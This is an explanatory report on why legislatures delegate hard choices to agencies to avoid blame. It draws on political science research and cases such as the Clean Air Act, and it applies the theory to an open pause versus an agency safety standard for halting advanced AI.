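# Blame avoidance and delegation: why legislatures hand hard choices to agencies, and what this predicts for halting AI

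## What does it mean for a legislature to delegate a hard choice?

A legislature delegates when it passes a statute that leaves a policy choice to an agency, an official or a commission instead of making the choice in the text. An agency is a government body outside the legislature that makes or applies rules under powers given by statute. Legislatures delegate routinely, and usually with little controversy. For example, a legislature may pass a law requiring clean drinking water and leave unelected officials to decide how much lead is too much and how often water companies must test for it.

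Since the 1980s, political scientists have suspected that in some of these cases legislators hand over decisions that are bound to make people angry so that the anger falls on somebody else. The same motive could apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Some people want governments to halt development of the most capable AI systems, at least for a time, which would cost identifiable companies a great deal of money. A legislature could order a halt explicitly, or it could give an agency a safety test to administer and let the results trigger the halt.

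### From statute to rule to enforcement

In the United States, delegation starts with an act of Congress. Suppose Congress has told an agency to limit lead in drinking water. The agency publishes a notice of its proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority for the rule. Anyone interested may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and may change the proposal. It then publishes the final rule with its replies to the comments and a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later. These are the ordinary steps under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). An agency may skip the notice and comments in some circumstances, such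 as when they would be impracticable or when the matter is a military or foreign affairs function.

A rule made this way binds people as firmly as a statute does. A federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that an agency adopting such a rule "stands in the place of Congress and makes law."

The last step is enforcement, through inspections, fines, refused licences and lawsuits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch* notes that courts allow an agency to both write and enforce rules, as long as it stays within the authority Congress delegated and follows the required procedure.

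The White House, the courts and Congress can all influence what an agency decides. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before publication, checking their costs and benefits and whether they fit the president's policy preferences. Judges can strike a rule down as arbitrary or as beyond the agency's powers, and they can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. Congress can repeal a rule by statute, forbid the agency to spend money on enforcing it, or overturn it by a joint resolution that gets fast-track treatment, particularly in the Senate. So an agency's decision is usually one that the president's staff helped to shape and that judges and legislators chose not to overturn.

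How much the agency decides depends on the wording of the statute. At one extreme, the legislature sets a fixed limit, such as ten micrograms of lead per litre of water, and officials choose only how to take samples and whom to fine. A looser statute might set ten as a starting point and allow the agency to tighten it. An even looser one might require the agency to get the level as low as water companies can manage at reasonable cost, leaving officials to work out what is manageable and what cost is reasonable. At the other extreme, the statute provides only a word such as "safe" or "reasonable", and the agency decides the rest.

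A toxicologist can estimate how many people a given dose will harm, but no measurement settles how many is acceptable. A legislature that writes only "safe" into a statute delegates both questions to the agency, even though the word can look purely technical. The Congressional Research Service discusses a common complaint that the officials who write rules answer less directly to voters than members of Congress do. As a remedy, it suggests more exact statutes, which leave agencies less room to develop policy of their own.

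### Hard choices, blame and credit

In this report, a hard choice is one that imposes a visible loss on somebody, which has little to do with how complex the choice is. Closing a town's only hospital is simple to understand but very hard to vote for. Dividing up radio frequencies is easier for a legislature, even though it is very complicated, because most voters never notice it.

A halt to advanced AI would be a hard choice in this sense. The losers would be easy to identify. They would include a company that has already paid for the chips, its investors and staff, and the customers waiting for the product. The winners would be harder to identify, because anyone the halt spared from an accident would have no way of knowing it.

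Hood's *The Blame Game* argues that blame requires two perceptions: that somebody could have avoided a harm, and that a particular person or body is responsible for it. A farmer who loses a crop to drought may think nobody could have prevented the loss. If the crop died because an irrigation gate stayed shut, the farmer will look for someone to blame, but may never settle on anyone if three authorities shared control of the gate. Hinterleitner and Sager's (2016) *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* uses the same two elements and stresses that the second depends on how easily outsiders can see who did what. Because blame depends on what people believe, officials can escape it when they are responsible and lose office when they are not.

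Claiming credit is the opposite of taking blame. The political scientist David Mayhew gave the standard account in *Congress* (1974), which defines credit claiming as acting so that voters or other political actors believe one is personally responsible for something desirable the government has done. This is difficult for a member of Congress because there are 535 members. A member who says he brought a dam to the district may well get the credit, even if he had nothing to do with it. But if he says he is responsible for curbing inflation, hardly anyone will believe him, because many others supported the same bill and voters have no easy way to check who did the work.

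Members can keep quiet about many issues, but Mayhew points out that they cannot avoid making a record on hundreds of roll calls, and some interest groups go through those records to reward and punish members. He adds that most individual votes draw little attention at home, but a few become national showdowns that opponents bring up again at the next election, such as the Senate's 1963 vote on the nuclear test-ban treaty. A vote to halt AI could plausibly become one of these. Each member who voted yes would then be held individually responsible for the vote, but would share the credit for any good that came of it with everyone else who supported it.

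More recent evidence suggests that claiming credit helps members even less at the polls than they seem to think. *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) combines social media posts and email newsletters by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022 with survey experiments in which people read messages from a hypothetical legislator. In the experiments, people who read a credit claim thought better of the legislator, and more of them believed the claim than disbelieved it. Outside the experiments, members who claimed more credit had no higher approval among their constituents, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a small advantage. The likely reason is that almost no constituents see the claims, since an estimated 1 to 5 per cent subscribe to their member's newsletter or follow the member online.

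If that is right, a legislator who delegates a decision gives up little credit with ordinary voters, though perhaps more with interest groups and journalists, who do pay attention. Simas and colleagues studied credit claims, not blame, so their results don't establish that blame is the stronger force. Voters who never hear about a member's achievements might never hear about an unpopular vote either. Blame may still reach more of them than credit does, because a rival candidate has good reason to spend money publicizing the vote.

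The usual argument for an imbalance rests on negativity bias, the tendency of voters to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. On this view, an incumbent loses more support when a plant with a thousand jobs closes than they gain when one opens. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, which gave the field its name, concluded that politicians care mainly about escaping blame for unpopular actions and only secondarily about collecting credit for popular ones. Blame avoidance is acting to escape being held responsible for a loss, even if that means giving up some credit. Weaver expected politicians to give up discretion even where keeping it would give them important chances to claim credit.

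Hinterleitner and Sager observe that an official who delegates a decision cannot easily claim credit if it turns out well, which limits when we should expect delegation. They also note that politicians respond to the threat they perceive. A member who feels secure may vote openly for something unpopular without considering delegation. Delegation should therefore be most tempting where things are likely to go wrong and many people will be watching when they do.

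### One stop, written two ways

An invented example shows what a legislature can and cannot change by delegating. Suppose that legislators want to stop companies from training AI models above a certain size, X. Training is the stage at which a developer's computers adjust a model to fit large quantities of data, and one way to measure size is by the amount of computation this takes. The drafters have two sentences in front of them:

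- "No one may train a model above size X."
- "No one may train a model above size X unless the agency finds it safe."

Suppose also that the agency requires evidence that developers can't yet produce before it will find a model safe. Then, whichever sentence becomes law, the same companies are barred from training the same models the next day.

The first sentence is an open pause, meaning a statute that itself stops a class of AI development, so legislators vote explicitly for the stop. The second leads to a halt by standard, in which development stops because an agency sets or applies a safety requirement that developers cannot meet. This second kind of halt depends on what developers can engineer as well as on the statute's text. If one developer learned to produce the required evidence, the second sentence would become an ordinary licensing law without being amended.

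For all that they stop the same work, the two sentences distribute the decision differently.

Legislators have to pass a statute either way. Voting for the open pause is voting to stop, but a legislator who votes for the safety test can tell an angry company that she voted for safety and that the company failed to deliver it. Her defence is weaker if engineers had testified beforehand that nobody could pass the test. Even without that testimony, a hostile newspaper could call the statute a ban, because it begins with "no one may train", just as the open pause does.

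A halt by standard also gives the agency much of the control over the trigger. The legislature alone picks the date of an open pause, but under a standard the agency also affects what stops, first when it decides what evidence to demand and again when it turns an applicant down. How much control the agency has depends on the statute's exact wording. Under the sentence above, large models are illegal from the first day, before the agency has hired anyone. If the statute merely told the agency to write safety requirements for large models, nothing would stop until the agency had written them, and the agency alone would control the trigger.

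The lifting condition is the event, finding or vote that ends a halt. The open pause in the example has none, so it lasts until the legislature passes another statute. Drafters could add an expiry date or let the pause end when a named event occurs. The halt by standard ends when the agency makes a finding. The agency might make that finding because safety research had advanced or because a new president had appointed someone with a lower threshold, and the finding could be worded identically in both cases.

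The last element is the default, which is what the law provides if the agency does nothing. If the law bans training a large model unless the agency finds it safe, training stays stopped. If the law instead allows anyone to train a large model unless the agency finds it *unsafe*, training continues. Both laws leave the safety judgment to the same expert agency, but under the second, the developer benefits from every month of delay. Delay is likely, because agencies run short of staff and money, and the notice and comment steps take time even when everyone hurries. A court can order a slow agency to decide, which is different from ordering it to approve the training.

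These features don't always occur together. A legislature might stop training by name and still allow an agency to lift the stop, or it might let an agency impose a stop that only a new vote could end. Real bills are longer and messier than a single sentence, and their labels are a poor guide to who makes the decision.

If legislators fear blame as much as Weaver supposed, a halt by standard should be easier to enact than an open pause, unless the companies concerned see what the test would do to them and fight it just as hard. But a halt by standard may also reduce accountability, by making it harder for citizens to find out who made the decision and to reward or remove that person for it. Citizens can look up how their legislators voted on an open pause, but after a halt by standard, they may find that legislators voted only for safety and officials only applied the test.

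## How is delegation supposed to shield legislators from blame?

A voter can punish a legislator for a cost only if she can connect the two. If her water bill doubles, she has to notice the increase, work out that a government decision caused it, and find out what her own representative did to bring that decision about. If she fails at any step, the legislator is fairly safe from blame. The political scientist Douglas Arnold described these steps in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) and used the term "traceability" for how easily a citizen can follow a cost back to a legislator's recorded vote.

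Delegation mainly obstructs the last step. If Congress had voted to require the expensive filters that pushed up the bill, a rival candidate could look up the incumbent's vote and put it in an advertisement. If Congress had instead voted for safe water and an agency had ordered the filters four years later, the rival would find only a vote for safe water. The incumbent could also join the voter in complaining about the agency.

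The delay between a statute and the rules made under it also helps shield legislators. Hinterleitner and Sager, citing Arnold, describe how officeholders write policies so that the benefits come early and the costs come late or fall on many people at once. A statute that delegates tends to have this timing automatically, because legislators get credit when the bill passes and the expensive rules come later.

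### The Clean Air Act of 1970

The law professor David Schoenbrod has argued since *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that members of Congress delegate largely to avoid blame. His *Delegation and Democracy* (1999) describes legislators who write popular goals into a statute and claim credit for them, while unelected officials take much of the blame for the costs and for any promised benefits that fail to arrive.

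One of Schoenbrod's main examples is the Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue regulations that would protect health from every harmful pollutant, everywhere in the country, by fixed deadlines, and it let citizens sue the agency if it failed. The bill's chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, promised all Americans clean air by the end of the decade. According to Schoenbrod's *Cleaning Out the Statutory Junk* (2018), the bill passed almost unanimously because legislators could take credit for healthy air without deciding how to achieve it.

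The EPA could not meet the deadlines without drastic measures, such as taking most of the cars off the road in Southern California. In 1973 it proposed petrol rationing for the Los Angeles area. The rationing never happened, and Congress pushed the deadlines back in 1977. Schoenbrod reports that legislators blamed the agency both for missing the deadlines and for the burdens it imposed.

The near-unanimous vote is weaker evidence of blame avoidance than it looks, because a bill that most legislators sincerely support and whose costs they underestimate should pass as easily as one that hands out credit and postpones the costs. Schoenbrod's own account allows for sincere optimism. He notes that the federal government had recently built the interstate highways and landed people on the Moon, and that voters had lost faith in agencies with broad mandates, so legislators felt pressure to guarantee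 results.

He has better evidence from a project he helped lead, starting in 2007, which worked out how to clean up the environment at lower cost. When he and a colleague presented it on Capitol Hill, people from both parties said they wished Congress had already enacted the proposals but doubted it ever would, because updating the statutes would make legislators take responsibility for deciding how clean is clean enough. This is an advocate's recollection of private meetings, but it is at least direct testimony about motives.

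Schoenbrod also points to the fast-track procedure for overturning agency rules, which Congress created in 1996 and used successfully only once in the next 20 years. He attributes this partly to legislators' reluctance to vote on hard choices, but acknowledges that presidents tend to veto attempts to undo their own appointees' rules. The veto may well matter more, since Congress used the procedure often in 2017, when a new president wanted his predecessor's rules gone.

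The Clean Air Act also suggests that delegation doesn't require vague wording. The 1990 version is about as long as a 450-page book and contains 940 passages ordering the EPA's administrator to do something. Congress specified exactly many of the results it wanted but left the EPA to make painful decisions about how to get them. A law on AI could be just as exact about the safety developers must achieve and still leave an agency to announce that nobody has achieved it.

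The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whose criticism Schoenbrod quotes at length, thinks that detailed statutes undermine the theory. Voters don't read bills, so legislators can hide an unpopular choice in a technical provision about as easily as they can leave it to an agency. That is probably true of many passages in the Clean Air Act, but it is less true of a one-sentence ban on training large AI models, which newspapers could print in full.

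### Eight ways to avoid blame

Passing a decision to somebody else is only one of the eight strategies that Weaver listed in 1986. Politicians who might have to close a town's hospital, for example, could try any of these:

- Limit the agenda: keep the closure from coming to a vote.
- Redefine the issue: present the closure as a merger that will improve care.
- Throw good money after bad: subsidise the hospital for another few years, so that the loss doesn't happen yet.
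- Pass the buck: let a commission decide which hospitals should close.
- Find a scapegoat: blame the hospital's managers, or the previous government.
- Jump on the bandwagon: drop their support for the closure once they see how unpopular it is, and join the protest.
- Circle the wagons: get every party to vote for the closure together, so that voters can't single anyone out.
- "Stop me before I kill again": adopt a rule that ties their own hands, such as a formula that closes any hospital with fewer than a certain number of patients.

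Politicians can combine these. A commission that picks the hospitals also becomes a convenient scapegoat once it announces its list. Legislators give up a choice when they adopt a formula, as they do when they delegate, but with a formula no official makes the choice for them. Congress could use a formula in an AI law, stopping all training automatically once any model reached a certain score on a named test.

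Twight (1991), in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, summarises when Weaver expected politicians to put avoiding blame ahead of their other aims. They would typically do so when they think a policy will bring large losses to one part of their constituency and large gains to another, because their other aims depend on staying in office. In a passage that Hinterleitner and Sager quote, Weaver warned that politicians who fail to avoid blame "are likely to find themselves unemployed."

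Hinterleitner and Sager point out that an officeholder needs formal authority to delegate a task, that the officials who receive it may resist, and that nobody can delegate everything. But an officeholder can get some protection from blame without giving the decision away completely. For example, officials who decide whether to release potentially dangerous prisoners early often rely on a commission of experts to back them up, even though they remain politically responsible.

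### What the legislator gives up

A legislator who delegates loses some credit as well as some blame, so delegation is worthwhile only if the blame avoided outweighs the credit lost. This tradeoff is central to the political scientist Morris Fiorina's argument in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1982). He started from a narrower question than the one people usually cite him for, which was why Congress sets up agencies to regulate when it could write a law and leave the courts to enforce it.

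He listed several possible answers. Legislators might believe that agencies are better at regulating, hold an ideology that favours administrators, or be unsure how regulation will work out. They might also want to avoid the political damage of regulating directly. He drew no firm conclusions, but he doubted the common explanation that modern problems are too complex and legislators too busy. He thought politicians find the time and cope with the complexity when they have a reason to.

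Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson (1982), in *A Theory of Legislative Delegation*, set out the part of his reasoning that concerns credit and blame. Suppose a member of Congress is deciding who should enforce a regulation and knows exactly whom it will help and hurt. If the courts enforce a specific statute, the member gets all the credit from those who gain and all the blame from those who lose. If an agency enforces it, the agency takes some of each. The member should prefer the agency when it takes much more of the blame than of the credit, and the courts when the agency would take more of the credit. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, restate this condition in nearly the same terms, though they reject the idea that Congress delegates without restraint.

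This implies that Congress should favor agencies most when regulation does most districts more harm than good. If most districts gain from a regulation, their legislators want the credit and prefer a statute that courts enforce. Fiorina therefore wrote that widespread support in Congress for an agency "might make us suspicious about the scope of the anticipated benefits."

How much credit and blame shifts to the agency also depends on who is paying attention. A trade association can afford to find out which legislators did what, so its members know whom to thank or punish whatever form the law takes. Unorganised voters are easier to mislead. Delegation therefore suits legislators best when a regulation benefits an organised industry at everyone else's expense. The industry knows which legislators to thank, and members of the public who notice the cost put some of the blame on the agency.

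Fiorina expected the opposite where the beneficiaries are scattered and the losers are organised, which he thought was true of much environmental law. In those cases, he expected Congress to rely more on precise statutes and the courts. This counts against the hope that delegation would make it easier to halt AI, because a halt would also have scattered beneficiaries and organised losers. AI companies would know which legislators had voted for the test that stopped them, while members of the public who welcomed the halt might credit the agency or no one at all.

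Aranson and colleagues thought this part of the argument confused how precise a statute is with who enforces it, and overlooked the private interests that benefit from environmental regulation. For AI, it also matters how much of the blame would come from the companies. Ordinary customers and small investors might lose something too, and they would find it harder than the companies would to tell whether legislators or officials were responsible.

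Agencies have other attractions for legislators. Officials don't stand for election, so they can tolerate widespread anger better than most members of Congress can. A member can denounce an agency in public and then help individual constituents deal with it, and political scientists call this help casework. Fiorina thought this might even give members a perverse reason to create burdensome regulation. Schoenbrod adds that casework, unlike a vote, leaves no public record, so a member can do it for both sides of the same dispute. Courts are far less useful for casework, because judges are better insulated from political pressure and don't have to answer to a congressional committee about their budget every year.

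Aranson and colleagues doubt that voters often recognize this arrangement or that challengers often campaign on it. Exposing it would benefit most voters only slightly, so it is hard to build a campaign around. Voters would also have to work out why legislators had delegated, which is difficult because there can be good reasons to delegate. An agency that employs toxicologists is a sensible place to send a question about lead in drinking water, even if legislators also want to avoid blame.

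### A simple model of credit and blame

Some arithmetic helps to show when delegation changes what a legislature enacts. The version here is a simplification of Fiorina's reasoning, and the numbers are invented. Let B be the credit a legislator would get for voting openly for a measure, and let C be the blame, in the same units, such as votes gained or lost at the next election. The legislator has three options:

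- An open vote yields B − C.
- Delegation yields bB − cC, where b is the share of the credit that the legislator keeps and c is the share of the blame.
- Doing nothing yields 0.

Suppose that a legislator who delegates keeps 60 per cent of the credit but only 30 per cent of the blame, so b = 0.6 and c = 0.3. If the credit for an open vote is 100, the best option depends on the blame as follows:

| Blame (C) | Open vote | Delegation | Doing nothing | Best option |
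|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 48 | 0 | Open vote |
| 80 | 20 | 36 | 0 | Delegation |
| 150 | −50 | 15 | 0 | Delegation |
| 250 | −150 | −15 | 0 | Doing nothing |

Comparing the formulas two at a time shows where the best option changes. Delegation beats an open vote when bB − cC is greater than B − C, which rearranges to C/B > (1 − b)/(1 − c). That threshold is 0.4/0.7 here, or about 0.57. An open vote beats doing nothing when C/B is below 1, and delegation beats doing nothing when C/B is below b/c, which is 2.

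This gives four zones:

- When C/B is below about 0.57, the legislator does best to vote openly and keep all the credit.
- From 0.57 to 1, both an open vote and delegation are better than doing nothing, but delegation is better still.
- From 1 to 2, the legislator would vote against the open measure and for the delegated one.
- Above 2, the legislator supports neither, and if enough colleagues are in the same position, nothing passes.

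The zone from 1 to 2 matters most for a halt to AI, because it is the only zone where delegation gets a measure enacted that would otherwise fail. In the zone from 0.57 to 1, legislators would act openly if they could not delegate, so delegation only protects them from blame.

These results depend on the legislator shedding more blame than credit. If the agency instead takes half of each, delegation yields half of B − C, which is worse than legislating directly when B − C is positive and worse than doing nothing when it is negative. Delegation is then never the best option, and the middle zones disappear. The same is true if the legislator sheds more credit than blame, which could easily happen when organised losers know whom to blame and scattered beneficiaries credit the agency.

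The model also assumes that voters don't blame legislators for doing nothing. That may be reasonable for an obscure pollutant, but not in the month after a disaster. Suppose voters do blame the legislator for inaction, so that its payoff falls from 0 to −30. With b = 0.6 and c = 0.3 as before, an open vote is better than inaction until the blame for it reaches 130, up from 100. Delegation is better than inaction until the blame reaches 300, up from 200. Anger about inaction therefore makes both forms easier to pass, and also widens the range in which only delegation can pass.

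Delegation can also be a legislator's best option when credit and blame shift equally, provided that doing nothing would be worse. Suppose that an open vote brings 100 units of credit and 120 of blame, and that delegating shifts half of each to the agency. The legislator then has a net loss of 20 from an open vote and 10 from delegating, compared with, say, 30 from doing nothing. When legislators feel that they have to do something unpopular, delegating reduces their loss as long as the agency takes some share of both the credit and the blame.

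The model differs from Fiorina's argument in important ways. As Aranson and colleagues present it, he was comparing two ways of enforcing a rule Congress had already decided on, whereas in a halt by standard an agency might write much of the rule itself. The model keeps his assumption that everyone knows what the rule will do, so B and C are the same whether the legislator votes openly or delegates. It adds the option of doing nothing, and it treats b and c as fixed, although they would vary with how organised the winners and losers are. B and C would also differ between legislators, so one might support an open vote while another with different constituents would accept only delegation.

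### When nobody knows what the agency will do

Legislators often have little idea what an agency will decide, and they may prefer it that way. Aranson and colleagues, developing another of Fiorina's ideas, compare this kind of delegation to a lottery.

In their example, Congress has to choose a limit for a pollutant between 0 and 20 parts per billion. It could write 10 into the statute, or leave the choice to an agency that is equally likely to pick any limit in the range, so the average outcome is also 10. Legislators who like taking risks will prefer the agency.

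A smaller version with made-up values shows why. Suppose the agency will pick a limit of 0, 10 or 20 with equal probability. A legislator allied with environmental groups values a limit of 0 at 100, a limit of 10 at 20, and a limit of 20 at 0. Delegating is worth 40 to her on average, twice as much as a guaranteed limit of 10. A legislator allied with industry has the reverse values, so delegating is also worth 40 to him. Both vote to delegate, each hoping to win. If both had valued the compromise at 60, delegating would have been worth only about 53, and they would have written a limit of 10 into the statute.

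So the argument works only if legislators care much more about winning than about avoiding defeat. Although economists usually assume that people dislike risk, Aranson and colleagues reply that people with intense preferences often gamble and tend to be involved when regulatory laws are first written. The theory comes from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, who showed that an ambiguous option defeats an equivalent certain one in a majority vote if most voters are willing to take the risk.

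Uncertainty remained central to later work on the choice between agencies and courts. Fiorina (1986), in *Legislator Uncertainty, Legislative Control, and the Delegation of Legislative Power*, returned to what legislators do when they can't predict how others will use the power they hand over. Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, treats the choice as a problem of uncertainty and risk.

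Aranson and colleagues think the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways, began as a lottery of this kind. Railway executives thought a commission might turn out friendly or hostile. Reformers, who had had bad experiences in the courts, preferred a commission but knew it could go wrong too. Legislators didn't even agree on what the bill meant. One representative complained that some colleagues supported a phrase because it meant one thing, while others supported it because it meant the opposite.

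The legislators may have had motives other than avoiding blame. Law & Liberty's *Competition Between Courts and Agencies* describes a contest over who would control the outcome. The Senate favoured a commission because senators would have to confirm its members and could expect them to lean towards the Senate's preferences. Supporters of a rival bill wanted the courts to enforce the law because they feared that the Senate, and through it the railways, would have too much influence over a commission.

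A safety test for AI could attract a coalition like the railway bill's. Legislators who want a halt might vote for the test because they expect developers to fail it, while opponents might vote for it because they expect developers to pass. The bill could then become law without a majority in favour of a halt. This would be an advantage over an open pause, and it wouldn't depend on voters blaming the agency. The advantage would disappear if everyone knew that developers would fail.

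### Asbestos, from promotion to blame

Twight argues that politicians can also partly control how much blame a loss brings them, by making it harder for people to find out what the government is doing or to organise against it. They might give a statute a misleading name, bury an unpopular provision in a popular bill, or spread a harm so thinly that no one has much reason to fight it. This is easier when an issue is complicated and harder when journalists are paying attention.

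Twight studies asbestos, which causes diseases that take many years to appear. People had known about its dangers since at least the mid-1930s, but the US government mainly promoted the industry until well into the 1970s. Twight explains the change with a sequence of four strategies. While few people understand a harm, politicians can openly take credit for helping the industry that causes it. As specialists inside and outside government learn more, politicians keep helping the industry but advertise their help only to the people who benefit, and work harder to conceal the harm from everyone else.

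Blame avoidance begins once politicians can no longer deceive the public, because a rival can then win votes by taking up the cause of the people who were harmed. Before that, politicians would have little reason to shift blame, since they would face hardly any. Twight distinguishes an early stage of blame avoidance from a full-scale one.

Twight treats credit claiming and blame avoidance as strategies that the same politicians use at different times, whereas Weaver generally put blame avoidance first. She finds that US asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s is consistent with her sequence. A single case can't establish much more than that, especially since the diseases developed slowly, which might have led to a late change of policy whatever politicians were trying to do. In the simple model, C was close to zero for decades and then rose sharply, by which time many of the legislators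 who had supported the industry had already received their B.

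## What other reasons do legislatures have to delegate?

*How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* (Clouser McCann and Shipan, 2021) examined significant federal laws from 1947 to 2016, using a database of agency regulation and searches of the laws' text, and found that more than 99 per cent of them delegated to federal agencies. Fear of blame is unlikely to explain all of this delegation, since many of those laws presumably made few people angry. It is more useful to ask why Congress delegates more in some laws than in others, and several of the answers have little to do with blame.

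### Expertise, time and trust

Legislatures also delegate because their members lack the time and knowledge to decide everything themselves. In 2013, federal agencies issued over 2,800 final rules while Congress passed 72 laws, according to *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz 2015). Circumstances also change after a law passes, and a legislature that needs more than a simple majority to act will struggle to keep up. Callander and Krehbiel argue that delegation helps such a legislature because an agency can adjust policy without a new statute. If these are the main reasons, we would expect Congress to delegate most when a subject is technical or changes quickly, whether or not voters are angry about it.

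Congressional staff give similar reasons. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman surveyed 137 of them, from both parties and both chambers. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, reports that 99 per cent said drafters leave gaps for agencies to fill on details of implementation, and 93 per cent said they do so on matters within an agency's expertise. Fewer than 40 per cent said drafters leave major policy questions to agencies. Staff may be reluctant to tell a researcher that their employers are dodging blame, so the survey supports expertise as a motive more strongly than it counts against blame avoidance. In a second article from the same survey, Bressman and Gluck report that staff repeatedly cited personnel, the structure of Congress and its procedures as influences on the details of a bill, so some vague clauses may have no strategic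 motive.

In *The Once and Future Legislature*, Bull (2025) analyses the statutes behind two years of major regulations and disputes the view that Congress cannot give agencies detailed instructions. The study's publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, wants Congress to take back policymaking from agencies.

Legislators may also delegate because voters trust agencies more than they trust Congress, as the legal scholar Jed Stiglitz argues. In late 2017, about 35 per cent of Americans trusted Congress and 45 per cent trusted the executive branch, according to The Regulatory Review's summary of his argument, *Voters' Distrust of Legislators Drives Agency Lawmaking*. Stiglitz's argument differs from blame avoidance because voters who distrust Congress may want it to delegate and may thank their representative for doing so.

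### The cost of writing the details

Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Writing the details of a law takes up committee time that members could spend on work that does more to get them re-elected. Committee members also tend to trade favours by supporting each other's pet projects. The notorious example is the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, in which Congress wrote detailed tariffs and largely let the protected industries supply the numbers.

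Delegation spares Congress this work, but the agency may do something Congress doesn't want. Reversing the agency's decision by statute normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree, so the agency has some room to depart from the original bargain. Legislators should therefore delegate up to the point where the risk of losing control outweighs the time and committee bargaining saved.

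Tax policy is technical and takes up a great deal of legislators' time, yet Congress writes it in detail. Epstein and O'Halloran attribute this to legislators' desire to control the tax breaks they can give to particular companies and industries. If the need for expertise alone determined delegation, Congress would delegate much more tax policy than it does.

Their theory's three main predictions are that Congress will delegate more when the president shares its aims, when the views of the committee handling a bill differ from those of other members, and when the subject is complex.

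To test them, Epstein and O'Halloran collected 257 important laws from 1947 to 1992. They used summaries by Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covers Congress, to count each law's major provisions and work out how many gave the executive branch discretion. On average, 28 per cent did. They then looked for 14 kinds of constraint on the agency, such as an expiry date, a spending limit, compulsory public hearings or a right of appeal. Their measure of discretion is:

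discretion = r − r × (k/14)

Here r is the share of provisions that delegate, and k is the number of kinds of constraint in the law. If half of a law's provisions delegate and it contains seven of the 14 kinds of constraint, its discretion is 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25. The average law scored only 0.18, and 25 laws gave no discretion.

Discretion was about four percentage points lower under divided government, when the president's party did not control both chambers. This counts against the theory that legislators delegate mainly to have a scapegoat, because a president from the other party would make a better one. Discretion was higher when the committee was out of line with its party, and also when committees held more hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran treat as a sign of complexity. Hearings are a doubtful measure of complexity because committees also hold them to find out who opposes a bill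 and how strongly, so a subject that is merely controversial could look complex.

The differences between subjects are harder to interpret. Many of the laws that gave agencies no discretion dealt with taxes, Social Security (the public pension system) or the minimum wage. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that legislators who delegated only to avoid hard choices would not have written detailed laws on such contentious subjects. But many of these laws handed out benefits, such as Social Security increases in 1952 and 1973, a higher minimum wage in 1955, and tax cuts in 1965 and 1975. Fiorina would have expected legislators to want full credit for these. Detailed laws that imposed obvious costs, such as the Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950, are better evidence against blame avoidance.

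The laws that gave the most discretion tended to concern defence, the environment, health and social policy. Epstein and O'Halloran suggest that mistakes in these areas can be disastrous while good policy brings little political reward. This closely matches Weaver's description of when politicians put avoiding blame first.

They also found that discretion generally declined after the 1960s, and they argue that a blame theorist would have to believe policy choices had become easier. But discretion declined because legislators added constraints, while the share of provisions that delegate stayed roughly constant. A legislator can require an agency to hold hearings and file reports and still let it take the blame for the decision.

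### Binding future majorities

Legislators may also delegate to make a policy last. A majority that passes a law can lose the next election, and its successors may want something else. In 1975, William Landes and Richard Posner argued that independent courts help solve this problem, because judges who don't depend on the current majority can enforce a bargain that an earlier one made. That makes the original law worth more to the interest groups that lobbied for it. Terry Moe later used similar reasoning to explain how legislatures design agencies, as did Kenneth Shepsle and Murray Horn in their work together.

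Central banks are the standard example of delegation as a commitment. A government might promise low inflation, wait for workers and companies to agree wages on that basis, and then let prices rise to boost employment. Workers who see this coming will ask for higher wages from the start. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz describe the usual solution, which is to give control of monetary policy to an independent bank that has less reason to break the promise.

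A legislature can sometimes bind its successors without delegating. Moe, quoted by Epstein and O'Halloran, wrote that the most direct method is to specify in great detail what an agency must do, even though the agency may then work badly. The alternative is to protect the agency from later politicians, for example by giving its heads fixed terms. Either way, legislators who expect to lose power should avoid giving broad discretion to officials whom the next president can replace. *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (Lavertu, 2013) cites research by David Lewis finding that Congress is more likely to shield new agencies from presidential control when government is divided.

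Supporters of an AI halt may worry about the next president as well as the next Congress. An open-ended pause would give them more protection than a safety test run by the president's appointees, because lifting the pause would take another statute. If they chose a test anyway, they should want it run by an agency that the president could not easily control.

The desire for control can also be hard to distinguish from the desire for credit. *Legislating for Litigation* argues that Congress writes more detailed statutes when it relies on lawsuits to enforce them, partly because later politicians find courts hard to control. Fiorina expected the same combination when legislators wanted credit. So we couldn't tell which explanation was right just by finding detailed statutes and court enforcement together.

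### Influencing the agency afterwards

The legal scholar Neomi Rao (2015) argues in *Administrative Collusion* that individual members of Congress can gain from delegation even when Congress as a whole loses power. Passing a law takes a majority in both chambers, but individual members can influence an agency through oversight, its budget, or direct contact with its officials. This is often an easier way to serve their interests than legislating, so they may prefer to share power with the executive branch instead of competing with it. Rao's argument challenges the usual assumption among courts and lawyers that Congress will be careful not to delegate too much because it loses power when it does.

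Rao's argument extends Fiorina and Schoenbrod's point about casework. It implies that members should prefer agencies they can influence. Legislators who want to bind their successors should instead prefer agencies that are hard to influence. If Congress gave AI safety testing to a commission that neither the president nor individual members could easily pressure, a desire for influence would be a poor explanation for that choice.

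Rao lists escaping responsibility for particular regulations among the benefits of delegation, so she doesn't present influence as an alternative to blame avoidance. If a safety test stopped a company from training a model, a legislator from the company's district could publicly support the test while privately pressing for a quick approval.

### Does Congress delegate more when voters are watching?

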